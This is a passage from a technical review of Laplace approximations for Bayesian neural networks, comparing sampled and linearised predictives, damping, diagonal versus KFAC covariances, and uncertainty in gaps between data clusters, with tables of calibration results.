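| Input | MAP network | Linearised predictive | Sampled-network predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (training point) | 97% | 79% | 71% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% | 73% |
| 6 (training point) | 99% | 99% | 75% |

The sampled-network column hardly changes with the input because about a quarter of the sampled networks have the step reversed and are confidently wrong everywhere on the right. At the input 3, Immer and colleagues found that the sampled predictions form two peaks, one near 1 and one near 0. The true posterior and the linearised predictive have only the peak near 1. Linearising still lowers the prediction at the training point 2 from 97 per cent to 79.

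Immer and colleagues conclude that the bad predictions come from the choice of predictive, not from the posterior. Using the GGN amounts to linearising the network, so the Gaussian belongs to the linearised model and predictions should come from that model too. For regression with constant noise, the Gaussian is the linearised model's exact posterior. But it is still a poor approximation to the original network's posterior, as the negative slopes show, so predicting with the original network requires a different distribution over weights.

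### The same comparison on images

Immer and colleagues repeated the comparison on image classifiers with KFAC posteriors. They chose the prior precision on validation data separately for each method, so the sampled-network predictive used the best value they tried for it. The CIFAR-10 results below come from a network with only convolutional layers. The results on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small grey images of clothing, come from a network with both convolutional and fully connected layers. The unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits for FashionMNIST.

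| Data set and predictive | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | OOD-AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MAP network | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
| CIFAR-10, sampled networks | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| CIFAR-10, linearised | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |
| FashionMNIST, MAP network | 91.4% | 0.258 | 0.017 | 0.864 |
| FashionMNIST, sampled networks | 84.4% | 0.942 | 0.411 | 0.945 |
| FashionMNIST, linearised | 92.3% | 0.244 | 0.012 | 0.955 |

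On CIFAR-10, sampling made the classifier's predictions almost useless. Its NLL was 2.11, close to the 2.30 that comes from giving all ten classes equal probability. The ECE did not reveal this failure, at 0.095 for the sampled networks and 0.084 for the linearised predictive, because a classifier that is right a fifth of the time with correspondingly low confidence is fairly well calibrated.

On FashionMNIST, the sampled networks still classified 84 per cent of images correctly, but their average confidence was only about 43 per cent, which follows from their ECE of 0.411 and the fact that they were underconfident throughout. They still separated digits from clothing much better than the MAP network did, so their uncertainty estimates ranked the inputs usefully even though the confidence values were far too low.

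The damage depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, sampling from the posterior of a smaller network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers lowered accuracy only from 77.4 to 72.5 per cent, though it nearly doubled the NLL. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the sampled-network predictive got worse as Immer and colleagues added layers. Depth may help a posterior with independent weights trained for the full network, but it didn't help the Laplace posterior in this experiment.

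The linearised predictive doesn't always match the MAP network either. On a set of 1,797 small handwritten digits, with a full GGN covariance, the NLL was 0.094 for the MAP network, 0.250 for the linearised predictive and 0.875 for sampled networks. The linearised result was even worse with a diagonal covariance, so the choice of covariance matters even after linearising. On CIFAR-10, Immer and colleagues also wrote the linearised model as a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions, and fitted it to 3,200 training images. This version keeps all the correlations between weights, and its ECE was 0.017, compared with 0.084 for KFAC.

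### How damping hides the problem

In *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks* (2018), Ritter, Botev and Barber reported that KFAC posteriors gave better uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data than a diagonal Laplace approximation or dropout, which switches off random units. They sampled full networks but didn't run into the collapse on CIFAR-10. Immer and colleagues attribute this to damping, the workaround that adds $\sqrt{\delta}$ to the diagonal of both Kronecker factors instead of adding $\delta$ to their product.

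Damping can only overstate the precision, so it shrinks the covariance and pulls the sampled weights towards the MAP estimate. How much it shrinks the covariance depends on how the scale is split between $A$ and $B$, which should not matter. Multiplying $A$ by ten and dividing $B$ by ten leaves the estimated curvature unchanged but changes the damped posterior. In a direction where both factors have an eigenvalue of 1 and the prior precision is 1, the correct precision is 2, but damping gives 4 before the rescaling and 12.1 after it.

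In the experiments by Immer and colleagues, damping raised the accuracy of sampled networks on CIFAR-10 from 21.7 to 80.8 per cent, with an ECE of 0.052. For fully connected networks, damped samples were still less accurate than the MAP network, at 93.1 against 98.2 per cent on MNIST and 83.3 against 88.1 per cent on FashionMNIST. Damping made little difference to the linearised predictive, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.2 per cent with damping and 81.4 per cent without it.

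Good predictions from a damped posterior are therefore weak evidence that the Gaussian from the Laplace formula is a good approximation, because the samples come from a much narrower Gaussian. Raising the prior precision hides underfitting in a similar way. In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) needed a large prior precision to sample meaningful networks on CIFAR-10, and they warn that this shrinks the predictive uncertainty almost to zero.

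### Flat directions that are only flat at first

Roy and colleagues attribute the underfitting to the directions in which the GGN has no curvature and the posterior therefore keeps the prior's variance. A step in such a direction does not change the linearised network's outputs on the training data, but a large enough step changes the real network's outputs, because these are constant only to first order.

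A linear network with one input and 100 hidden units shows the size of the effect. Let $f(x) = \sum_i u_i v_i x$, with all 200 weights equal to 0.1, so that $f(1) = 1$. The training set is 1,000 copies of the input 1 with target 1.01. With a noise variance of 1 and a prior precision of 10, these weights are a MAP estimate. The data constrain only the direction in which all the weights increase together. The posterior precision in that direction is 2,010, so the linearised output at $x = 1$ has a variance of 2/2,010, or about 0.001.

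The variance is 0.1 in the other 199 directions. When $u_i$ and $v_i$ both move, the real network's output changes by their linear effect plus the product of the two movements. Each product has a variance of about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the hundred products together have a variance of about 1. The sampled networks' outputs scatter around the target with a standard deviation of about 1, when a thousand observations should have narrowed it to 0.03. Even a million copies of the example would not reduce this scatter, because they add no curvature in those 199 directions.

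More training data helps when the new examples constrain new directions. Roy and colleagues increased the amount of training data while keeping the number of weights fixed, and sampled networks underfitted less as the GGN gained rank. This also explains why sampling from a posterior over fewer weights often gives good predictions. In a last-layer Laplace approximation, the network is already linear in the weights, so moving along a flat direction of the GGN doesn't change the predictions on the training data.

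### The same function with different weights

Flat directions exist because many weight settings compute the same function. Roy and colleagues use the network $f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$, where dividing $w_1$ and multiplying $w_2$ by the same positive number leaves the function unchanged. These equivalent settings lie on a curve, but a Gaussian centred on the curve extends along a straight line that soon leaves it.

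The Gaussian also depends on which of the equivalent weight settings training found. With one training example at $x = 1$, noise variance 1 and prior precision 1, the weights (1, 1) give a Jacobian of (1, 1) and a linearised output variance of 2/3. The weights (0.1, 10) compute the same function but give a Jacobian of (10, 0.1) and a variance of 0.99. Linearising doesn't remove this dependence, which becomes negligible only when the prior is weak compared with the data.

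If training converges, weight decay selects (1, 1) in this network, because that pair has a smaller sum of squares than any other with the same product. Weight decay can't select a solution in networks with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs to a standard mean and variance. Multiplying the weights just before such a layer by any positive constant leaves the outputs unchanged, so weight decay can always reduce the loss by shrinking those weights further. The regularised loss therefore has no minimum, and there is no MAP estimate to expand around. Halving the weights doubles their Jacobian and quadruples their curvature, so the posterior depends on when training stopped. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) found that the assumptions of linearised Laplace interact poorly with normalisation layers and stochastic training, particularly when the method is also used to choose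 hyperparameters.

### The limits of linearisation

A linearised prediction needs the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. For ten million weights and 1,000 classes, the Jacobian for a single input has 10¹⁰ entries, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Computing it row by row takes 1,000 backward passes, whereas averaging 30 sampled networks takes 30 forward passes. With ten classes, the Jacobian takes only ten backward passes, so the two methods are much closer in compute. Once the output covariance is known, sampling more outputs takes almost no time, because each sample is a draw from a Gaussian with one dimension per class.

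Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022) write in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* that this kind of computation limits linearised Laplace to small networks, small output spaces and small data sets, and they propose a sampling method for larger problems. Deng, Zhou and Zhu also address the method's inefficiency, which remains even with the GGN, in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*. Practitioners usually reduce the computation by using a KFAC, diagonal or last-layer posterior, but the first two reintroduce covariance errors that linearising doesn't correct.

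The linearised model can also predict outputs that the network cannot produce. In the tanh classifier, no setting of the weights can produce a logit above 5. At the input 3, the linearised logit has a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of 2.74, so it has a 39 per cent probability of exceeding 5. In regression, the mean of the linearised prediction is always the MAP network's output, so averaging over the posterior adds error bars but cannot correct the prediction.

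### Following the curve

Several methods keep the original network and change the distribution over weights instead. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) takes a draw from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian and uses it as a starting velocity. The weights then travel from the MAP estimate along a geodesic, the curved-space equivalent of a straight line, on the surface formed by the training loss. Climbing this surface adds to the distance travelled, so the path tends to bend towards regions of low loss. In the paper's example of logistic regression on separable data, an ordinary Laplace draw gave a poor classifier, and the geodesic with the same starting velocity ended at a good one.

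Every sample requires solving a differential equation, and each step of the solver computes a gradient and a Hessian-vector product of the training loss. Bergamin and colleagues reduce this computation by using random batches of the data. They report consistent improvements over ordinary Laplace approximations and less sensitivity to the choice of prior.

Their geometry can also make a correct posterior too narrow. In the one-weight regression at the start of the report, the Laplace Gaussian is exact, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A draw one standard deviation out moves 0.2 along the loss curve, mostly upwards, so it ends only 0.11 from the MAP estimate. With a hundred times as much data, the correct standard deviation is 0.02, and such a draw ends 0.004 away, a fifth of the right distance. The method is meant to fix underfitting, but here it causes overconfidence.

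Roy and colleagues instead simulate a random walk. Each step is small and uses the GGN at the current weights, and their preferred version, Laplace diffusion, moves only in directions where the GGN has curvature. They show that linearised Laplace corresponds to taking the whole walk in a single step. They tested the random walk on networks with 44,000 weights (MNIST and FashionMNIST) and 270,000 weights (CIFAR-10), with the same prior precision for every method.

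| Test accuracy | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Laplace diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

The accuracies support their diagnosis, since Laplace diffusion samples full networks and doesn't collapse. Their calibration figures are less reliable. On MNIST, Laplace diffusion had an average confidence of 98.8 per cent and an accuracy of 98.7 per cent. Under the usual definition, its ECE could then be at most about 0.025, but the reported value is 0.137. The reported NLL of 0.001 on FashionMNIST is impossible for a classifier that gets 9 per cent of images wrong.

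Roy and colleagues also point out that their argument depends on the exact GGN. Diagonal and block-diagonal approximations, the ones people use most on large networks, don't have the same flat directions, so it is unclear whether the random walk would work with them.

Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025), in *Walking on the Fiber*, sample networks without using curvature. They push copies of the trained network in random directions, running a few steps of gradient descent after each small push to bring the loss back down. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, then learns the shape of the resulting paths so that new samples can be drawn quickly. Unlike the spread of a Laplace posterior, which the data and the prior determine, the spread of this posterior depends on the size and number of the pushes.

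In their comparisons, the Riemannian method of Bergamin and colleagues had a lower NLL than linearised Laplace on all six tabular data sets. It also did better on CIFAR-10, where the posterior covered only the last two layers and the NLL was 0.84 against 1.93. Its calibration was similar to that of linearised Laplace on CIFAR-10, with an ECE of about 34 per cent against 35, and worse on MNIST, with 47 against 29. Ordinary sampled Laplace had an ECE below 5 per cent on both, but its NLLs of 2.42 and 2.29 were about what guessing would give.

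The baselines in that comparison were weak. Linearised Laplace had an NLL of 0.96 on MNIST, whereas Immer and colleagues got 0.05 or less with KFAC. Reichlin and colleagues say such differences arise because Laplace methods are sensitive to the size and training of the MAP network.

*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) applies a Riemannian Laplace approximation, which gives a curved posterior, to generative models so that they reproduce less of their training data. It is less clear that the curve itself brings the benefit. David (2025), in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, builds a path of low-loss networks from the MAP estimate and samples full networks around it, with variance only in a few high-curvature directions. David also recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics for every sampled network, because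 the stored averages no longer match once the weights have changed.

On CIFAR-100, this lowered the ECE from 0.096 for the MAP network to 0.013. Most of the gain remained when David dropped the path and sampled only around the MAP estimate. Replacing the high-curvature directions with random ones raised the ECE but slightly lowered the NLL. The width of the Gaussian was tuned on validation data, so much of the improvement may come from leaving out most of the flat directions and choosing a good scale. On the much larger ImageNet, the version without the path reduced the ECE in all ten test splits, but temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one tuned number, did better on both ECE and NLL.

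## What do experiments on small networks and image classifiers show?

On test data similar to the training data, a diagonal Laplace posterior usually makes a classifier underconfident, much more so than a posterior that keeps correlations between weights. The clearest evidence comes from comparisons that use the linearised predictive for every posterior, because the collapse of sampled networks can hide the effect of the covariance. The exceptions are mostly small regression problems and independent-weight posteriors fitted by optimisation instead of by inverting the curvature at the MAP estimate.

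### Eight tabular data sets

In the most complete comparison, from 2020, Immer and colleagues trained classifiers with two hidden layers of 50 units on eight small data sets from the public UCI repository. They randomly split each data set ten times into 70 per cent training, 15 per cent validation and 15 per cent test data. For each split they trained networks at ten prior precisions and, for each method, kept the one that did best on the validation data. All predictions below came from the linearised network, except those of the MAP network.

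| Data set | Examples | ECE, MAP network | ECE, full covariance | ECE, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 214 | 0.192 | 0.159 | 0.222 |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 0.092 | 0.089 | 0.131 |
| Cancer | 569 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| Australian credit | 690 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.094 |
| Vehicle | 846 | 0.064 | 0.078 | 0.210 |
| Waveform | 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.109 |
| Digits | 1,797 | 0.016 | 0.141 | 0.256 |
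| Satellite | 6,435 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.118 |

The diagonal had a higher ECE than both the full covariance and the plain MAP network on all eight data sets. The gap from the full covariance was more than four standard errors each time. Accuracy barely changed. The largest drop from the full covariance to the diagonal was 1.4 points, on the vehicle data. The NLL there rose from 0.428 to 0.618, so almost all the damage was to the confidence values.

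Accuracy can sometimes show whether calibration error comes from overconfidence or underconfidence. On the digits, the diagonal posterior classified 96.0 per cent of test examples correctly. Confidence can't exceed 100 per cent, so overconfidence can add at most the share of wrong answers, 0.040, to the ECE. At least 0.216 of the ECE of 0.256 must therefore come from underconfidence. This argument is weak for the vehicle data, where 19 per cent of the answers were wrong and overconfidence could explain most of the ECE.

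The theorem on training-set variance suggests that the diagonal approximation should be underconfident, but it assumes that both posteriors have the same prior precision. Here the prior precision was tuned separately for each method, and the diagonal approximation was still underconfident. One reason may be that the prior precision also served as the weight decay during training. Raising it narrows the posterior but also pulls the network's weights towards zero, so the search could not correct the posterior's width without changing the network.

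Keeping all the correlations also helped little on familiar data. The full covariance matched or slightly improved on the MAP network's ECE on the four smallest data sets and was worse on the four largest. On the digits, its ECE was 0.141, against 0.016 for the MAP network. A full-covariance Laplace posterior can be underconfident too, and the diagonal approximation adds to the error.

Immer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single hidden layer. The diagonal again had a higher ECE than the full covariance on all eight data sets, but the gap was smaller than before on seven of them. On the satellite data, for example, the ECE was 0.090 for the diagonal and 0.044 for the full covariance. The smaller gaps fit the calculation in which the diagonal's excess variance grew as weights were added, though removing a layer also changes the function the network computes.

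### Independent weights without the excess caution

The same experiments included a well-calibrated diagonal posterior. Immer and colleagues linearised each network, then fitted a Gaussian to the linearised model's posterior by variational inference, a step they call refinement. With a diagonal covariance, refinement lowered the ECE from 0.210 to 0.071 on the vehicle data, from 0.256 to 0.027 on the digits and from 0.118 to 0.022 on the satellite data. On every data set, the refined diagonal's ECE was lower than the unrefined full covariance's or within 0.001 of it.

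After refinement, the full covariance had a lower ECE than the diagonal on three data sets, a higher one on three and the same on two. The assumption of independent weights therefore can't fully explain the diagonal Laplace posterior's poor calibration.

This doesn't contradict the result that inverting the diagonal of the precision gives the best fit with independent weights, because that result holds only for Gaussian posteriors. A classifier's posterior isn't Gaussian, since the curvature of its loss depends on the logit. Averaging the curvature over the posterior, as variational inference does, can therefore give a different width from using the curvature at the MAP estimate.

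The difference is large for a confident classifier. In the earlier example, the network predicts each of 10,000 training examples correctly with 99 per cent confidence, and the logit depends on 1,000 weights with derivatives of +1 or −1. Each example has a curvature of 0.0099 at the MAP estimate, and diagonal Laplace gives the logit a variance of 10. A logit that varies this much is often near zero, where the curvature is 0.25, so the curvature averaged over the posterior is larger than at the MAP estimate. The fitted posterior therefore narrows until its width matches the averaged curvature. With the centre held fixed, this happens at a curvature of about 0.03 per example and a logit variance of about 3.4. The averaged confidence is then 95 per cent, compared with 89 per cent under diagonal Laplace.

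In a related explanation, Immer and colleagues attribute the narrower refined posteriors to variational inference's tendency to concentrate on one peak. Refinement also moves the centre of the Gaussian to the optimum of the linearised model, which may explain some of the improvement.

The refined diagonal did less well on Immer and colleagues' two-dimensional toy problem, where the network had more than 2,700 weights and only 265 training examples. They describe the diagonal Laplace posterior as underconfident and the refined diagonal as overconfident, while the two full-covariance posteriors behaved similarly. They report that neither diagonal posterior meaningfully separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and conclude that diagonal approximations are often too crude for practical use.

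These judgements come from plots, with no exact posterior for comparison. The plots cover a square from −4 to 4 in both inputs, including regions with little or no data. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set would contain few points in those regions. This may be why the refined diagonal looks overconfident on the toy problem and well calibrated on the tabular data. A diagonal narrow enough to predict well near the data has even less variance in the directions that the data do not constrain.

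Mean-field variational inference, which trains the original network with independent random weights, had a lower ECE than the diagonal Laplace posterior on five of the eight data sets. On the vehicle data, its ECE was 0.058 against 0.210, but its accuracy was only 71.7 per cent, compared with 81.4 per cent for the diagonal Laplace posterior and 82.7 per cent for the MAP network.

### Image classifiers

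Immer and colleagues also compared the diagonal with KFAC on six combinations of image data set and network, training each five times. The mixed networks have three convolutional and three fully connected layers. The table gives the ECE of the linearised predictions, the MAP network and the full-covariance Gaussian process mentioned earlier.

| Data set and network | MAP network | Diagonal | KFAC | Gaussian process |
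|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.006 | 0.094 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, mixed | 0.002 | 0.103 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 0.026 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| FashionMNIST, mixed | 0.017 | 0.136 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed | 0.045 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional only | 0.066 | 0.348 | 0.084 | 0.017 |

In every row, the diagonal's ECE was at least four times KFAC's, and its NLL was also higher. Unlike on the tabular data, the diagonal sometimes lowered accuracy noticeably. On the mixed FashionMNIST network, its accuracy was 2.8 points below KFAC's. KFAC was about as well calibrated as the MAP network.

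Underconfidence must account for at least part of the expected calibration error (ECE) in two of the networks. With the mixed network, the diagonal posterior classified 98.1 per cent of MNIST images correctly, so overconfidence can explain less than 0.02 of its ECE of 0.103. With the purely convolutional CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 80.3 per cent, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.197 of the ECE of 0.348. If that network was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 45 per cent.

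The Gaussian process had the lowest ECE, or tied for it, in every row of the table. Immer and colleagues credit its full covariance, but part of the gain may come from the extra tuning of its prior. They built the Gaussian process on the best MAP network from each run and tuned the scale of its prior separately, while the diagonal and KFAC posteriors had to use the weight decay from training as their prior precision.

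### When the ranking reverses

KFAC's advantage over the diagonal disappears for sampled networks. On the same six combinations, with the prior added exactly, the diagonal had the lower NLL in four and KFAC in one. They tied on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where both had collapsed. For the fully connected MNIST network, the NLL was 0.369 with the diagonal and 0.576 with KFAC.

The diagonal's lower NLL may come from one error partly offsetting another. The diagonal gives too little variance to directions that are flat only to first order, where sampled networks predict poorly, and this keeps the samples closer to the MAP estimate. Both posteriors still did much worse than the MAP network, whose NLL was 0.061.

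Ritter and colleagues had found the opposite in 2018, but they used damping, which artificially narrows the KFAC posterior. When Immer and colleagues added the same damping, KFAC beat the diagonal on all six combinations, with an NLL of 0.304 against 0.369 for the fully connected network on MNIST and 0.265 against 0.809 for the mixed network on FashionMNIST. The 2018 result is weak evidence about covariance structure because the two posteriors also differed in how they added the prior.

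KFAC's advantage in continual learning is better supported, though it concerns accuracy and not calibration. Daxberger and colleagues credit Ritter and colleagues with greatly improving on the diagonal approximation in this setting. In their own test, a network learned ten versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels in a different order. The KFAC posterior reached about 96 per cent accuracy after the last task, the highest of the methods they compared.

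### The verdict in Laplace Redux

Daxberger and colleagues compared most combinations of weight subset, covariance structure, tuning method and predictive approximation on standard image data sets. They concluded that diagonal approximations "perform significantly worse than KFAC and are therefore not suggested". The detailed results behind this conclusion cover accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the detection of unfamiliar images, but give little information about calibration on familiar data.

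The gap is much smaller in the one comparison for which they give exact numbers. They trained a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST three times for each covariance structure and averaged 100 samples for each prediction.

| Covariance | Test NLL | Accuracy | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0.302 | 89.4% | 29.5 s |
| KFAC | 0.282 | 89.9% | 30.6 s |
| Full | 0.285 | 89.8% | 62.8 s |

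The standard errors of the NLLs are 0.004 or 0.005, so the diagonal appears to be worse, but only by 0.020. On the same data set, Immer and colleagues found a gap of 0.153 between the diagonal and KFAC with their mixed network. Tuning may account for much of the difference between these gaps. Daxberger and colleagues adjusted the prior precision during training by maximising the evidence, so each covariance structure affected the trained network. With only three runs and a different network, the comparison can't establish that tuning was the reason.

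The diagonal also saved little computation compared with KFAC, predicting only about 4 per cent faster in the table. KFAC did about as well as the full covariance in half the time.

In Laplace Redux, Daxberger and colleagues found that treating only the final layer of a trained network as uncertain usually works better than treating all its weights as uncertain, because it causes less underfitting. For a CIFAR-10 network, this raised memory use from 11 to 12 megabytes. The default last-layer posterior has a KFAC covariance, which includes correlations between weights. Its good results come from restricting which weights vary, so they don't justify ignoring correlations between the final-layer weights.

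### Ranking inputs by uncertainty

A covariance even cruder than the diagonal is sometimes enough to rank inputs by uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) gives every weight the same variance. The epistemic variance of a predicted probability is then proportional to the squared length of its gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute.

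They tested this on toy problems small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the true posterior. On three two-class problems, the Pearson correlations between each method's variances and the true ones across inputs were 0.95, 0.65 and 0.86 with equal variances, and 0.95, 0.68 and 0.86 with a Laplace covariance computed from the curvature. On a nonlinear regression problem, the Laplace covariance did much better, at 0.93 against 0.73 for equal variances.

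Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that posterior curvature hardly matters in their classification problems. The form of the estimate may explain this more simply. For two classes, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$, so the variance contains the square of that factor. The square is 0.0625 at even odds and about 0.0001 at 99 per cent confidence, a ratio of more than 600. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how close the network's probability is to a half, whatever covariance one uses. Regression has no such factor, so the pattern of the covariance affects the result more.

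Another test used classifiers with between 12 and about a million weights on a problem with concentric rings. The rank correlation between the equal-variance estimates and the true posterior was high for the smallest networks, lower for intermediate ones and 0.87 for the largest. It began to rise again roughly when the weights outnumbered the training examples. In such networks most directions in weight space keep the prior's variance, so a posterior with equal variances describes them better.

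None of these correlations would detect the underconfidence in the experiments above, because they don't depend on the scale of the variances.

### A small regression problem

The most favourable recent result for diagonal Laplace comes from a network with 83 weights. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) compared diagonal Laplace with their own method, which sends Gaussian summaries forwards and backwards through the network and uses them to update a separate Gaussian for each weight. They drew a one-dimensional function from the network's own prior and generated 200 noisy observations of it, so the model and the prior were both correct by construction.

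For the Laplace approximation, Herbrich and colleagues trained the MAP network with weight decay matched to each layer's prior, took the diagonal of the exact Hessian and averaged the predictions of 1,000 sampled networks. They measured calibration by counting how often the true values fell within intervals of different widths, at 500 points inside the range of the training inputs and 500 outside it. Over 20 random data sets, the median calibration error was −0.10 for diagonal Laplace and −0.09 for message passing. They conclude that neither method was systematically overconfident.

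Diagonal Laplace was also more stable than IVON, a variational optimiser that treats the weights as independent. IVON diverged on 14 of the 20 data sets, even though Herbrich and colleagues had chosen its settings by a wide search. Laplace avoids this problem because it trains an ordinary network first, without randomly sampling the weights, and then computes the curvature once.

The two methods did about equally well, but message passing also treats the weights as independent, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of ignoring correlations between weights.

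A diagonal posterior also could not have been very underconfident near this training data, because in regression its linearised output variance, summed over the training examples, can't exceed the noise variance times the number of weights. With 83 weights and 200 examples, the average is at most 0.42 times the noise variance, so a typical prediction interval would be at most 19 per cent wider than one that allowed for noise alone. This limit is only approximate for the predictions of Herbrich and colleagues, because they sampled full networks. By contrast, the fully connected MNIST network of Immer and colleagues had about 1.5 million weights and at most 60,000 training images, or at least 25 weights per image.

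A classifier could be much more underconfident with the same 83 weights and 200 examples. The corresponding limit applies to the logit variances weighted by $p(1-p)$, which is small for a confident prediction. If a two-class network gave every training example 90 per cent confidence, the weight would be 0.09 and the average logit variance could reach 4.6. Averaging over the posterior would lower the confidence to about 79 per cent. This may be why the diagonal approximation did badly on the satellite data, where the network had about as many weights (roughly 4,700) as training examples (roughly 4,500).

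## How do the estimates behave away from the training data?

On inputs like the training data, a diagonal Laplace posterior usually has too much variance. It also has too little variance in weight directions that the data don't constrain, and this error matters more away from the training data because predictions there often depend on those directions. The effect differs between inputs in a gap between two clusters of data, inputs far outside all the data, and ordinary images from a new source.

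### Gaps between clusters of data

Methods for choosing experiments, such as active learning and Bayesian optimisation, need a model that is uncertain wherever it has no observations, including regions with data on both sides. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested this on noisy observations of a sine wave, with inputs in two clusters separated by a gap. The network had one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and linearised Laplace with a full covariance both gave narrow error bars at the clusters and wide ones in the gap. Mean-field variational inference gave error bars of about the same width in the gap as at the clusters. Foong and colleagues left sampled Laplace out of the plot because its error bars were so wide that they would have filled it.

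Foong and colleagues then looked for the same failure in real regression data from the UCI repository. The usual test set is a random sample, so most test points have training points all around them. To create a gap, they sorted the examples by each input variable in turn, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. On two data sets, energy and naval, the log-likelihoods of the MAP network and of mean-field variational inference were dozens or hundreds of nats lower than those of linearised Laplace. (Ten nats correspond to a probability density about 22,000 times lower.) On three others the MAP network was competitive with the Bayesian methods, so a gap in one variable doesn't always make prediction hard. Linearised Laplace was the only method that did well on the random splits without failing badly on the gap splits.

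Those Laplace results come from full covariances and tanh networks, since ReLU units caused problems with linearisation. They don't carry over to a diagonal covariance, as a network with four hidden ReLU units shows. The input weights are fixed and the output is

$$f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) + w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1+x) + w_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + w_4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose there are 100 training examples at $x=-1$ and 100 at $x=1$, with noise variance 1 and prior precision 1. The output is $2w_1 + w_4$ at $x=-1$, $2w_2 + w_3$ at $x=1$ and $w_1 + w_2$ at $x=0$. Raising $w_1$ by 1 and lowering $w_4$ by 2 raises the output at $x=0$ by 1 without changing the output at either training input, so the data do not constrain this direction in weight space.

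| Covariance | Output variance at the training inputs | Output variance in the gap, at $x=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.010 | 0.40 |
| Diagonal | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Diagonal, with 100 copies of each hidden unit | 1.30 | 0.40 |

With the full covariance, the variance is 40 times higher in the gap than at the data. With the diagonal, the variance in the gap is a quarter of that at the data and 80 times smaller than with the full covariance, because independent weights can't represent the trade-off between $w_1$ and $w_4$. Foong and colleagues describe this more generally. If the weights are independent, any variation that widens the predictions in the gap also disturbs the fit at the data.

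The last row is for a network with 100 copies of each hidden unit and their outputs divided by 10, which leaves the prior over functions and the exact posterior's predictions unchanged. The diagonal approximation's variance happens to be right in the gap, but it is 130 times too large at the training inputs. In both networks, the diagonal approximation gives higher variance at the training inputs than in the gap, and multiplying all its variances by a constant can't change which is higher.

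Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a limit for every Gaussian with independent weights, however one obtains it. Take a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer and two inputs $p$ and $q$ on a straight line through the origin, one on each side. For any input $r$ between them that is closer to the origin than either,

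$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

A similar bound holds along lines that cross a coordinate plane at right angles. A network that has very little uncertainty at two clusters on opposite sides of the origin must therefore also have very little uncertainty between them. Foong and colleagues list diagonal Laplace among the methods the theorem covers.

Their theorem concerns sampled networks, but the linearised predictive satisfies the same bound. With a diagonal covariance, the output variance is the sum over the weights of the squared derivative times the weight's variance. The input to a hidden unit is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, so a unit that is active at $r$ is at least as active at $p$ or at $q$. The output's derivatives with respect to that unit's weights are also at least as large in magnitude at that end, because they depend only on the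 unit's activation and the size of the input coordinates. Each unit therefore adds no more variance at $r$ than at one of the two ends.

Better training can't remove this limit. Foong and colleagues trained independent-weight posteriors to match a variance curve with a peak in the middle, without any data to fit, and the posteriors still underestimated the peak. The limit disappears with two or more hidden layers, where Foong and colleagues prove that independent weights can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions on a bounded region. But in their experiments with deeper networks, variational inference could still give too little variance in the gap. A diagonal Laplace posterior has less freedom than a variational one, because the curvature at the MAP estimate fixes its variances.

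The covariance structure also matters when only the last layer is uncertain. In the 2019 workshop paper on in-between uncertainty, Foong and colleagues trained the input weights of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network and put a posterior on the output weights alone. A full covariance gave higher variance in the gap in the training data. Independent output weights can't do this, because the variance is then a sum of squared ReLU units with positive coefficients. That sum is a convex function of the input, so it can't be larger inside the gap than at both edges. The same argument applies to a diagonal last-layer Laplace posterior on such a network, but not to deeper networks, whose final features need not be convex.

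### Inputs far from all the data

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As we scale an input $x$ by a growing factor $t$, $tx$ eventually stays in one region. From then on the logit grows linearly with $t$, so the MAP network's confidence tends to 100 per cent. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that this happens for almost every input.

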